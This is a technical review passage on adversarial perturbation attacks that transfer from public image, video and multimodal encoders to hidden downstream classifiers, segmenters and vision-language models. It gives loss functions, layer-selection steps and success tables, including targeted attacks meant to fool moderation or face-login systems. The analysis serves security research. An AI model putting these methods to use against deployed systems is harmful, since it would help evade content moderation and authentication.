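A universal pattern is a compromise because the same pixel changes have to work on every image. An attacker who already has the image can tailor all of the allowed pixel changes to it. This usually requires no surrogate images, but the attacker must have time to run the image through the encoder a few dozen times before the classifier receives it.

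### How the Downstream Transfer Attack chooses its layers

Each layer of a vision transformer updates the class token and the vectors for the image's tiles, called patch tokens. With tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 photograph has 196 patch tokens. The Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA), by Zheng and colleagues, compares the clean and altered images token by token. At layer k it computes the token similarity,

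average over all tokens t of cos(gₖ(x)ₜ, gₖ(x + δ)ₜ),

and uses PGD to make it as low as possible.

A simpler measure would join the 197 tokens into one vector of 151,296 numbers and compute a single cosine. Zheng and colleagues argue that cosines between such long vectors all tend towards the same value. Joining the tokens also weights each one roughly in proportion to its squared length, so a token ten times as long as each of the other 196 would account for about a third of the result. Averaging the tokens' separate cosines gives every token the same weight. In their tests, the averaged version did only slightly better, and not in every case.

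The choice of layer matters more. For a transformer with 12 layers, the search goes like this:

1. Add random noise to the image and attack layer 1 for three steps. If the token similarity there falls below 0.25, stop and use the result.
2. Otherwise, start again from fresh noise and attack layers 4 to 12 all at once.
3. Find the four layers whose similarity fell the furthest.
4. Start again and attack only those four.

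The attack needs at most 43 steps per image, including 20 each for the second and fourth stages. Trying the 12 layers one at a time for 20 steps each would take 240 steps. The shorter search works because the middle and deep layers rank in much the same order whether they are attacked together or separately.

As noted earlier, MAE is weakest in its early layers, DINO in the middle ones and AugReg in the deepest, so on MAE the search probably often ends at the first stage. Zheng and colleagues also found that attacks producing lower token similarity on the public encoder succeeded more often on the tuned classifier, whichever layer they targeted. An attacker can measure this similarity without access to the victim, so it would be a useful guide. But Zheng and colleagues plotted the relationship only for CIFAR-10, and it is not exact. Over all ten tasks, attacks on AugReg's middle layers succeeded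 more often than attacks on its deep layers, even though the deep layers reached the lowest similarity.

Another of their measurements helps explain why the perturbations still work after fine-tuning. They gave the same image to the public encoder and the tuned one and compared the tokens at layer 8. The two sets of tokens were more similar for altered images than for clean ones, so tuning had changed the response to the perturbation less than the response to ordinary photographs.

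### Results on ten fully fine-tuned tasks

Zheng and colleagues compared DTA with Ban and Dong's universal pattern and with the older feature-distance attack, applied to each image separately. They used the same tasks, full fine-tuning and budget as in their test of the universal pattern. The table gives the average error in per cent. Random guessing would give an error of about 96 per cent.

| Encoder | Universal pattern | Feature distance, per image | DTA, per image |
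|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 94.7 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| AugReg | 34.4 | 93.6 | 96.4 |
| DINO | 23.0 | 82.5 | 88.1 |
| Average | 50.7 | 82.5 | 93.1 |

The benefit of fitting the perturbation to each image depends on the encoder. The gain was more than 60 points on AugReg and DINO, but almost nothing on MAE, where the universal pattern had already ruined the classifiers' accuracy.

Most of DTA's lead over the older per-image attack comes from MAE, probably because the older attack targeted layer 8 in all three encoders, which is a poor choice for MAE. On the other two encoders, DTA led by 3 and 6 points. Zheng and colleagues also tuned the settings of every attack and reported the best results. An attacker who can't test on the victim model couldn't choose settings this way.

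DTA was also less effective on some datasets. Against DINO classifiers, it caused 97–99% error on cars, birds, aircraft, food and CIFAR-100, but only 75% on CIFAR-10 and 37% on house numbers.

The paper's comparison of AugReg transformers by size has the wrong mid-sized results for the universal pattern, and it is unreliable for DTA too. It lists the mid-sized model's DTA errors as 71% on house numbers and 86% on CIFAR-10, while the main results list them as 90% and 92%.

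### Class token or patch tokens?

DTA treats all tokens alike. Pulfer and colleagues tested which ones an attacker should aim at, using frozen DINOv2 encoders with linear heads for classification and segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the model and the correct answer assign to that class by the number that either does, and then averages over the classes. The perturbations had a typical size of about 2.6 out of 255 per pixel value, much smaller than in the tests of DTA. These are the percentages for the small DINOv2:

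| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Output of the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Output of the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |

Attacking the patch tokens caused more classification errors than attacking the class token, even though the class token summarizes the image. Patch tokens were also the better target in the next larger DINOv2. The class token draws on the patch tokens at every layer, so damage to them reaches it too, although the patch attack changed the class token's direction less than the direct attack did.

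The last two rows are for an attacker who has one of the heads. An attack fitted to the segmentation head still left 41% of images correctly classified, whereas the patch-token attack ruined both tasks. In these results, an attacker who doesn't know the task loses very little by attacking the encoder alone.

In this experiment the last layers were the best targets and the middle ones the worst. Attacking the class token at layer 6 left accuracy at 91%, compared with 27% at layer 3. Pulfer and colleagues don't explain why the middle layers were such poor targets. The encoders and victim models differ from those in the search on DINO, where layers 7–9 were the weakest, so the two results may not conflict. A head on a frozen encoder takes the last layer's output directly, so no later layer can weaken a perturbation made there. Full fine-tuning changes the last layers most, which makes them a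 riskier target.

The same approach works on systems without a classification head. Pulfer and colleagues reduced CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on an ImageNet test set from 56% to 0.03%. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) cut the small DINOv2's retrieval score from 84.5 to 0.5 out of 100 on a search task with photographs of Oxford buildings, using a perturbation budget of 3/255.

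They also attacked PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, through its frozen SigLIP image encoder. Plain PGD lowered its accuracy on open-ended questions from 77% to 52%. The SIA attack, which averages gradients over randomly resized, flipped and rotated versions of the image's blocks, lowered it to 33%. SIA is designed to keep perturbations effective when the image or model changes, but here it outperformed PGD even though the attacker had the victim's exact encoder.

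SIA also helps when the attacker's encoder differs from the classifier's. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on iBOT, a self-supervised transformer, and applied them to a classifier built on DINOv2. With a typical pixel change of 6.4 out of 255, PGD only reduced accuracy from about 90% to 85.5%, while SIA reduced it to 39%.

Perturbations can cause harms other than wrong labels. In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) altered images so that a detector built on DINOv2 or CLIP features mistook familiar subjects for unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. Whatever its task, a system that rejects unfamiliar images would then refuse to process an ordinary photograph.

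### Attacking the attention weights

Transformers update each token by mixing in information from the others, in proportions set by attention weights. Each token has one weight for every token, and these add up to 1. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attack these weights in the last layer. Their loss multiplies each weight between two patch tokens in the clean image by the same weight in the altered image, then averages the products. Minimizing it moves attention away from where it was in the clean image.

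Suppose a token's attention weights for three tokens are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the attack changes nothing, the products of the original and new weights add up to 0.66. If it changes the weights to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, the products add up to 0.17. If the original weights are equal, the attack can't change the sum, which is always a third.

A second part of the loss is the distance between the clean and altered embeddings. The attack rescales the two parts at each of its 250 steps so that they count equally. (As published, the formula would make the attack reduce the embedding distance, so it presumably lacks a minus sign.)

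Silva and colleagues tested each part alone and both together, on encoders with the same weights as the attacker's:

| Task and measure | Budget | Clean | Attention only | Embedding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-type classification, success rate | 2/255 | – | 86.4% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Finding a photograph's caption, right one missing from top ten | 2/255 | – | 74.8% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
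| Writing captions, similarity to human captions | 8/255 | 1.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Segmentation, mIoU | 8/255 | 42.0% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Depth estimation, error in metres | 8/255 | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.46 |

The embedding was the better target for classification and retrieval, and attention was better for captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. Silva and colleagues attribute this to the first two tasks depending on an overall summary of the picture, while the other three depend on how its parts relate to each other.

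Attention adds almost nothing to an attack meant to fool a classifier, only 0.5 points on the transformer in the table and 0.2–0.9 on two others. The attack also transfers poorly to a different encoder. When Silva and colleagues computed perturbations on a CLIP transformer and tried them on a CLIP ResNet, the combined attack spoiled the top caption for only 6.4% of photographs.

### Detection, segmentation and depth estimation

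The advantage of attention on segmentation and depth may come from a weak comparison. Kowalczuk and colleagues had already attacked the same two tasks, on the same sizes of DINOv2 and with the same budget, by increasing the distance between patch embeddings. Silva and colleagues cite that attack but leave it out of their tables, although they include the attacks on the segmentation and depth heads from the same benchmark. Put side by side, the two methods without access to the head are about equal:

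| Task and encoder | Clean | Attention weights | Patch embeddings | Attack with the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation mIoU, small DINOv2 | 42% | 0.8% | 1% | 1% |
| Segmentation mIoU, mid-sized DINOv2 | 45% | 1.0% | 0% | 1% |
| Depth error in metres, small DINOv2 | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 2.60 |
| Depth error in metres, mid-sized DINOv2 | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 2.74 |

The patch-embedding attack also takes 20 steps instead of 250. An attacker apparently needs to target the patch tokens to disrupt a task that depends on position, and it matters little whether they do so through attention or through the embeddings.

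Depth estimation is the only task in these tests where attacks are much weaker without access to the model's head. A depth model outputs a distance for each pixel, and an attacker with the head can keep pushing those distances away from the truth. Scrambling the embeddings without using the head makes the distances wrong, but not especially extreme.

All of these encoders were frozen, but Zheng and colleagues tested DTA on two systems that used a fine-tuned, mid-sized MAE transformer. One was an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object and is usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). This score rises as the detector finds more of the objects and falls as it produces more false alarms. The other system was a segmentation model.

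| Attack | Detection, mAP | Segmentation, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 48.1 |
| Feature distance, per image | 45.8 | 24.0 |
| Universal pattern | 35.7 | 17.5 |
| DTA, per image | 35.6 | 15.5 |

The detector kept more than two thirds of its score, partly because the attack altered only a square of 448 by 448 pixels in the upper left corner of the picture, and the detector could still find objects outside it. As in classification, the per-image attack did barely better than the universal pattern on an MAE encoder. There are no matching tests on detectors built from DINO or AugReg, where fitting the perturbation to the image would probably matter more.

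### When tuning changes the gradient

Several later attacks try to prepare for changes the attacker can't see. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, studied the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public segmentation model whose encoder people fine-tune for purposes such as medical scans. They describe the problem mathematically. An encoder's gradient is a product of one factor per layer, ∇f₁ × ∇f₂ × … × ∇fₘ. Tuning adds a term ∇hᵢ to each factor, so the victim's gradient is

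(∇f₁ + ∇h₁) × (∇f₂ + ∇h₂) × … × (∇fₘ + ∇hₘ).

Because the factors multiply, modest changes in many layers can add up to a very different direction, and the attacker's steps then go astray.

Their attack deals with this in two ways. First, it computes a universal pattern that works on most images and improves quickly when adjusted to a new one, and it starts from that pattern instead of random noise for each image. Second, it adds noise based on the gradients while it refines the perturbation, to imitate the unknown effect of tuning. Most of the computation happens before the attacker has seen the image, which suits someone who will have it only briefly.

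In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for a region of harmful perturbations around each image. They compute several altered copies of the image and treat them as the corners of a shape, such as a triangle. Any weighted average of the corners is also within the perturbation budget. The attack adjusts the corners to make the shape as large as possible while keeping the embeddings badly wrong throughout it, then picks a point in the shape at random. A perturbation from a broad harmful region should be more likely to keep working if the encoder changes than an isolated one.

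The experiments test the attack on original, adapter-tuned and fully fine-tuned versions of SAM, using five datasets. The abstract reports a 12.7% improvement over the best earlier attacks, but the introduction gives the figure as "up to 12.7%", so the typical gain is probably smaller.

### Attacks through open video encoders

A video encoder produces an embedding for each moment of a clip, and an attacker can perturb every frame. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, do this with the Transferable Video Attack (TVA), which increases the sum of three quantities:

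- the total difference between the clean and altered embeddings, entry by entry;
- a contrastive loss, which is high when an altered frame's embedding is hard to match with the clean version of the same frame;
- the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity between neighbouring altered frames, which breaks the continuity of the video.

The contrastive loss works in both directions. It compares each clean frame with all the altered frames, and each altered frame with all the clean ones. (The paper describes this as aligning clean and altered embeddings, but increasing the loss drives them apart.)

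The main test was action detection, in which a model has to find when each action in a long video begins and ends. The attacker had VideoMAE, a public encoder trained by hiding parts of videos, and made four steps with a budget of 8/255. Three of the victims used a frozen VideoMAE. The fourth, AdaTAD, had tuned it. These are the mAP scores on Thumos14, a standard set of videos:

| Attack | Three frozen-encoder models | AdaTAD |
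|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9–50.4 | 53.2 |
| Plain gradient steps, embedding difference only | 6.9–8.3 | 21.1 |
| FTM, the best earlier attack | 3.4–4.6 | 14.2 |
| TVA combined with FTM | 0.4–0.8 | 3.1 |

The striking AdaTAD result isn't evidence about full fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues call its encoder fine-tuned, but elsewhere they class AdaTAD as parameter-efficient tuning, the category that includes LoRA. On Charades, a second set of videos, AdaTAD's score fell from 36.1 to 5.7, compared with 8.8 for FTM alone.

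Nearly all the improvement comes from the contrastive loss. In a version of the attack with momentum, AdaTAD scored 19.2 when the attack used only the embedding difference. Adding the contrastive loss reduced the score to 4.8, while adding the continuity loss instead reduced it only to 17.9. Using all three reduced it to 4.1. When Lu and colleagues repeated the full attack on a subset of the videos with three random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.55, so the continuity loss may add nothing when the attack already uses the contrastive loss.

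TVA also attacks models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, through the frozen encoders inside them. The success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the attack changes. Across 20 kinds of question, TVA changed 42% of VideoLLaVA's correct answers, compared with 30% for the best competing attack. Against LLaVA-NeXT, an ordinary attack with momentum did almost as well as TVA, with a success rate of 51.5% compared with TVA's 52.8%.

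In a smaller test on LLaVA-NeXT, TVA scored 61% and the universal pattern from X-Transfer scored 32%. TVA did better partly because it fits the perturbation to each video and partly because it uses the victim's exact encoder, which X-Transfer doesn't need.

Perturbations computed on SigLIP also affected two commercial models whose encoders are private. With the budget doubled to 16/255, they changed 49% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers about which action a video showed, and 33% of GPT-5 mini's. Without a comparison with random noise, it is unclear how much access to SigLIP's weights helped the attacker.

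## Steering an unknown classifier towards a chosen answer

In most of the attacks so far, any wrong answer counts as success. But an attacker may want a particular answer, for example to make a moderation system treat a banned picture as harmless. They don't know which labels the victim uses, so instead of aiming at a label, they choose a target image and alter other images until the encoder gives the altered images nearly the same embedding as the target.

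The head sees only the embedding, so if two embeddings match exactly, any head must give both images the same answer. With a linear head, a close match is enough. Suppose the head gives the target image label i, with a margin of m over class j. If the altered image's embedding differs from the target's by e, the gap between the two scores is

m + (wᵢ − wⱼ)·e.

By the margin rule, the label stays i as long as e is shorter than the distance from the target's embedding to the nearest boundary. In the earlier two-number example, the embedding (2, 1) was 0.71 from the boundary. If that is the target's embedding, an altered image with embedding (1.6, 1.3) is 0.5 from the target, so it must get the same label, and its score gap is 0.3.

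For a targeted attack, this rule gives a condition under which the attack must succeed, whereas for an untargeted attack it gives only a condition under which the attack must fail. The attacker can measure e on the public encoder but doesn't know the distance to the boundary, so they make e as short as they can.

The attacker also doesn't control which label the unknown classifier gives the target image. A pet classifier will probably label a photograph of a dog "dog", but a traffic-sign classifier has to label it as some sign, and the attacker can't tell which. A target unlike anything the classifier is meant to recognize may also lie close to a decision boundary, in which case the altered image has to match it more closely. An attacker who knows roughly what the classifier does can choose a better target. To impersonate someone to a face-recognition system, for instance, they can use a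 photograph of that person.

### Early attacks on frozen encoders

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of impersonation in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*. One victim classifier combined a frozen public face encoder with a new head for 65 people. For 1,000 random pairs of photographs, the attack altered the first until its embedding was close to the second's, and the classifier identified the altered photograph as the second person in 92.6% of cases. With a frozen ImageNet encoder and a head that recognized 1,000 people by their irises, the figure was 95.9%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those at 8/255 or 10/255, because the budget limited a measure of visible distortion rather than the change to each pixel.

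On the face classifier, matching the target at layer 10 of 16 succeeded only 1.2% of the time, compared with 92.6% at the last frozen layer. A faint perturbation can't give early layers the lines and edges of another photograph. Ban and Dong's attack works at the first layer because it only has to disrupt that layer, which is evidently easier than making it imitate a particular picture.

Wang and colleagues also used the method to find out which encoder a victim had downloaded. For each candidate encoder, the attacker makes images with a target embedding of all zeros, instead of a photograph's embedding, and submits them to the classifier. A linear head that receives zeros outputs only its constants, which turned out to be nearly equal, so the right encoder is the one whose images produce almost even scores. On a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1, the right encoder gave at most 0.058 for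 each of seven classifiers, and the wrong ones gave at least 0.443. The attacker needs access to the classifier's scores, and the method works only if the victim left the encoder frozen.

An attack can also work without a target image. In *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, Rezaei and Liu (2019) start from a blank picture and change it until one entry of its embedding is very large and the others are zero or less. A linear head favours whichever class has the largest weight for that entry. The attacker repeats this for one entry after another and submits each picture to see which class the classifier returns. Rezaei and Liu attacked a face encoder whose embedding has 4,096 entries, but they usually needed only a few attempts to trigger a class. The attack suits someone who wants a face-login system to accept them as a registered user, no matter which one, and doesn't need the picture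 to look like a face.

### A generator aimed at one photograph

The Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack (TDAA), by Lei and colleagues, uses the per-image generator described earlier, G, to do the matching. The altered version of an image x is x′ = x + G(x). With g for the public encoder and t for the target image, the training loss is

L = 2‖g(x′) − g(t)‖ + ‖x′ − x‖.

The first term is the Euclidean distance between the embeddings, and the second limits the visible change to the image. Lei and colleagues call this the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders, although the 2018 attack had already steered hidden classifiers by matching embeddings. The generator is much faster than the older method, which took 2,000 steps, or about two minutes, per pair.

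The main experiments used ten ResNet18 encoders, all trained on CIFAR-10, and a single target photograph. The attack succeeds on an image if the classifier gives it the same label as the target, even if that label is wrong for the target. The table shows the average percentage success rate over the ten encoders.

| Surrogate images | CIFAR-10 task | STL-10 task | Animals-10 task |
|---|---|---|---|
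| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 60.8 |
| STL-10 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Animals-10 | 99.4 | 95.4 | 97.7 |

When the surrogate images came from the victim's dataset, the success rate averaged 97.5%. It averaged 89.5% for the other six combinations, mostly because CIFAR-10 surrogates did worse against Animals-10. The reverse combination worked almost perfectly, so the difference in subject matter can't fully explain the drop. A generator trained on CIFAR-10's tiny, enlarged photographs may not have learned to handle the detail in larger ones.

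Success rates also varied widely around the 60.8% average, from 98% for the SupCon encoder to 21% for MoCo v3. The low scores have different causes. With MoCo v3, the classifier still labelled 55% of the altered images correctly, so the attack often failed to change the label. With MoCo v2+, 27% of the images received the target's label and 14% kept the correct one, so at least 59% received a third label. The attack therefore usually moved the embedding out of its class but missed the target.

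Success also depends on the target photograph. Lei and colleagues tried nine others on SupCon, with Animals-10 surrogates. Averaged over the three tasks, success ranged from 84% for a butterfly to 100% for a sheep, with a mean of 91%. The original photograph had achieved practically 100% under the same conditions, so the main results are probably somewhat better than an attacker could expect from a randomly chosen target.

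A more serious problem is that the paper never gives the value of ε, the limit to which the method clips each perturbation. When Lei and colleagues raised the weight on the embedding distance from 2 to 5, the perturbations became noticeable. When they removed the image-quality term, the altered pictures no longer looked like the originals. A tight limit would have prevented that, so either the limit was loose or it didn't apply in that test. Although the paper reports that TDAA beat five older attacks, it isn't safe to compare these success rates with those of attacks held to 8/255 or 10/255.

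The uncertainty about the perturbation budget also affects the transfer results. Lei and colleagues trained generators on four of the encoders and used them against others, with CIFAR-10 as the task. Average success on the unfamiliar encoders ranged from 56% to 81%, depending on the source encoder, and individual results ranged from 4% to almost 100%. Different encoders don't share a coordinate system, so matching the target's embedding in one doesn't guarantee a match in another. To transfer, the perturbation must contain something that several encoders represent as typical of the target. Without a known budget, that could be a faint but visible trace of the target picture.

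TDAA also worked on CLIP ViT-B/32, which is larger and trained on far more varied pictures. Success was above 97% in eight of the nine combinations of surrogates and task. The exception was again CIFAR-10 surrogates against Animals-10, at 68%. (The paper's table labels its rows as downstream datasets, but the accuracy figures show that they are the surrogate sets.)

### Distance measures and shared patterns

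Euclidean distance was the only reliable measure when Lei and colleagues varied the loss. They compared three measures on six encoders and two tasks, using CIFAR-10 surrogates:

| Measure in the loss | Range of success over 12 tests | Tests with exactly 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 73–100% | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0–100% | 4 |
| Contrastive loss | 10–12% | 0 |

Each task has ten equally common classes, so an attack that did nothing would score about 10%, from images that the classifier already gives the target's label. A score of 0% means that the attack moved all of those images to other labels. Lei and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity fails because it ignores length, which, as noted earlier, can matter when a head has constants. But on MoCo v3 with STL-10 as the task, cosine similarity scored 100%, compared with 73% for Euclidean distance.

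The contrastive loss scored no better than leaving the images unchanged. This loss pulls each altered image towards its target and pushes it away from other images. Here all the altered images share a target, so there is nothing useful to push them away from.

*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation, because its contrastive loss works with many targets at once. Its generator takes the CLIP ViT-B/32 embedding of any target picture and produces noise to add to an unrelated photograph. The loss pulls the altered photograph's embedding towards that of its own target and away from those of the other targets in the batch. The generator learned from the 400 million online pictures in LAION-400M, without their captions.

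AnyAttack's noise depends only on the target picture, so an attacker can add the same noise to any photograph to imitate that target. One shared pattern worked poorly in the TDAA experiments described earlier, but the two attacks are hard to compare because AnyAttack has a stated budget of 16/255 and its published retrieval tests are on encoders other than the one that supplied the embeddings. Its best version also used two extra encoders and a generator fine-tuned on pictures from the downstream dataset, and a task-blind attacker wouldn't have those pictures.

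Even with this help, success was modest. The altered photograph retrieved a caption of the target picture as its top result 15% of the time on CLIP ViT-B/16 and 12% on ViT-L/14. One of the target's captions was in the top ten about 47–48% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated a target's caption as at least partly relevant to the altered picture in 31% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 38%. An older attack that barely worked on CLIP scored 0–2% on the same test, so chance probably explains few of these ratings.

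### Aiming at a caption or a sound

If the encoder maps images and text into the same embedding space, the target can be a caption. This gives the attacker more control over the label, because they can write "a photo of a tiger" instead of looking for a picture that the hidden head classifies as a tiger. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) used PGD to maximize the cosine similarity between an altered image or sound and a chosen text. They attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two public encoders that cover images, text and sound.

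Each test used 100 inputs, each with a random target. The attacked systems were zero-shot classifiers and a retrieval system that finds the caption for a sound. The limit for sounds applies to a spectrogram in ImageBind and to the waveform in AudioCLIP, so the sound results in the two columns can't be compared.

| Task | Limit on the change | Success, ImageBind | Success, AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
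| Image classification | 1/255 | 93% | 90% |
| Image classification | 4/255 | 100% | 100% |
| Sound classification | 0.01 | 67% | 98% |
| Sound classification | 0.05 | 100% | 99% |
| Finding a sound's caption | 0.01 | 48% | 95% |
| Finding a sound's caption | 0.05 | 99% | 99% |

The attack makes very small changes to an image to move its embedding towards that of a target caption. It succeeds more often than the classifiers label clean images correctly (67% for ImageBind and 27% for AudioCLIP), because the captions act as a zero-shot classifier's weight vectors, so moving an image towards one directly raises the score of that class. With a budget of 16/255, the altered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to their target captions on ImageBind, compared with 0.29 between real photographs and their own captions.

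Images made to attack one encoder work on another only if the two are closely related. Images made on a CLIP transformer succeeded 100% of the time on ImageBind, whose image encoder derives from one, but 1% of the time on AudioCLIP, which derives from a CLIP ResNet. Using a transformer and a ResNet together raised success to 90% on a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, but the images did not transfer to the finished version. On Amazon's private Titan encoder, 3% of images made on public encoders worked immediately. Success rose to 42% after an average of about 18,000 queries per image, but this requires the ability to query Titan, not just a copy of a public encoder.

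An image that matches a caption may still have an embedding far from those of photographs of the same thing. CrossFire, which Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, therefore turns the target text into a picture with an image generator and aims at that picture's embedding. They tested it on a system that generates new images from ImageBind embeddings. With the target "A huge tiger" and a perturbation budget of 16/255, 98% of the images the system generated from altered ImageNet photographs were classified as tigers, compared with 51% when the attack aimed directly at the text. All the image tests used this one target, and the classifier checking the results had only ten animals to choose from.

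Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, keep the caption as the target but add a term to the loss that holds the altered image on the photographs' side of the space. Let u be the direction from the average photograph embedding to the average caption embedding, and c the target caption's embedding. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the attack maximizes

cos(g(x′), c) + λ(c − g(x′))·u.

The second term penalises movement along u as the image's embedding turns towards the caption's. The attacker uses only the encoder to choose λ so that the embeddings of altered images lie about as far along u as those of clean images.

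On CLIP ViT-B/32 with a large budget of 32/255, attacks on zero-shot classification succeeded 100% of the time with or without the extra term. For captioning, the term raised success from 44% to 57% on one model and from 56% to 65% on another. A captioning attack counted as successful if the target was among the ten classes, out of 1,000, closest to the generated caption. Sawai and Zhou picked the best stopping point for each attack after seeing the results, which a real attacker couldn't do. It also isn't clear why the term helped, because staying on the photographs' side improved attacks even on a captioning model trained only on text embeddings, where the text side should have worked better.

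The most relevant test for classifiers with a trained head required the altered image to retrieve a photograph of the target class from 1,000 photographs, one per class. On ImageBind, aiming at the caption alone succeeded at most 63% of the time, and adding the extra term lowered the best result to 53%. A linear probe also learns its boundaries from photographs, so a perfect score against a zero-shot classifier is weak evidence that the same image would steer a probe. None of these caption-based attacks was tested on a linear probe. An attacker who expects a trained head would probably do better to aim at a photograph.

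## Success against linear probes, adapters and fully fine-tuned models

In the few experiments that allow a fair comparison, attacks computed on a public encoder usually work best against linear probes, less well against adapter-tuned models and worst against fully fine-tuned ones, as expected. But the best per-image attack is only slightly less successful against the more heavily tuned models, and the victim's task often affects success more than the tuning method does.

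### Adapters and full fine-tuning under the same attacks

Zheng and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They tuned three public transformers (MAE, DINO and AugReg) for ten tasks by full fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer, then attacked all 90 classifiers with a budget of 10/255. These are the average errors in per cent:

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 14.2 | 16.1 |
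| First-layer universal pattern | 50.7 | 63.2 | 66.5 |
| Feature distance, per image | 82.5 | 85.8 | 92.5 |
| DTA, per image | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |

All three attacks caused more errors on the adapter-tuned models than on the fully fine-tuned ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to adapters leaving the public weights, and the weaknesses in them, unchanged. They also found that the adapter-tuned encoders responded more like the public encoders than the fully fine-tuned ones did.

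For DTA, the paper's own attack, the difference is only about two points, and nearly all of it comes from two tasks on the DINO encoder. DTA caused 37% error against DINO classifiers for house numbers after full fine-tuning, 78% after LoRA and 90% after AdaptFormer. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 75%, 90% and 91%. On the other eight DINO tasks, DTA averaged 96%, 97% and 97%. With AugReg the order was reversed, by about a point.

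With AugReg, DTA caused more errors on house numbers after full fine-tuning (90%) than after LoRA (82%) or AdaptFormer (77%). House numbers look little like ImageNet's photographs, which might force full fine-tuning to change the encoder more, but such an unusual task evidently doesn't protect every fully fine-tuned classifier.

The tuning method matters much more for Ban and Dong's first-layer pattern, except on MAE, where the pattern caused about 95% error with all three methods. On DINO and AugReg, the size of the victim's images seems to matter a lot. Three of the ten tasks (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) use images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have to be enlarged for these encoders. The next table separates those tasks from the rest and shows how many percentage points the pattern added to the classifiers' error rate on clean images.

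| Encoder and tasks | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, three tasks with tiny images | 16 | 74 | 75 |
| DINO, other seven tasks | 9 | 19 | 27 |
| AugReg, three tasks with tiny images | 25 | 47 | 45 |
| AugReg, other seven tasks | 19 | 22 | 23 |

Full fine-tuning protected DINO classifiers very well on the tiny images and moderately on the others. For AugReg, it made almost no difference on the seven tasks with larger images. Perhaps full fine-tuning adjusts the early layers to blurry, enlarged pictures, which happens to remove the weakness that the pattern exploits. The three datasets of tiny images are also fairly large, so full fine-tuning has more examples with which to change the encoder. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

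The two adapter methods also differ little once clean errors are subtracted. Across all three encoders, the pattern added 49 points of error with LoRA and 50 with AdaptFormer, compared with 37 after full fine-tuning. More than half of AdaptFormer's apparent disadvantage against LoRA arises because its classifiers already made more mistakes on clean images.

LoRA classifiers were also easier to attack than fully fine-tuned ones when the encoder had been adversarially trained. Attacks on them succeeded almost ten percentage points more often, although the two kinds of classifier were about equally accurate on clean images.

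### Frozen encoders and full fine-tuning

Zheng and colleagues didn't test linear probes. Lei and colleagues compared frozen encoders with fully fine-tuned ones on the STL-10 task, using their targeted attack (TDAA). The table shows the percentage of altered images that received the target's label, averaged over three sets of surrogate images.

| Encoder | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
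| VIbCReg | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SupCon | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SwAV | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| SimCLR | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| NNCLR | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| ReSSL | 99.6 | 84.3 |
| MoCo v2+ | 98.5 | – |
| BYOL | 95.9 | – |
| MoCo v3 | 82.1 | – |
| W-MSE | 69.2 | – |

The strong results for fine-tuned encoders cover only the six encoders on which the attack was already almost perfect when they were frozen. The four without results include the two that resisted it best when frozen. An attack that barely reaches its target on a frozen encoder would probably fail more easily if the encoder changed, so fine-tuning would be most likely to matter in the missing cases.

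Lei and colleagues argue that success rates are high because a pretrained encoder is already close to convergence, so fine-tuning mostly trains the head and hardly changes the encoder. They don't report how much the weights changed. The ReSSL result is evidence against this as a general explanation. Success on ReSSL fell from 99% to 71% with CIFAR-10 surrogates and from 100% to 85% with STL-10 surrogates, but only from 100% to 97% with Animals-10 surrogates. Fine-tuning must have changed this encoder enough to make many of the perturbations fail, and how many failed depended on the attacker's images.

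STL-10 is also a weak test of fine-tuning because it has only 5,000 labelled training images. Zheng and colleagues found that DTA caused 88–89% error on DINO classifiers for STL-10 with all three tuning methods, so testing only on STL-10 would have missed the large differences they found on house numbers. Sensitivity measurements by Nern and colleagues also showed that full fine-tuning can change an encoder a great deal.

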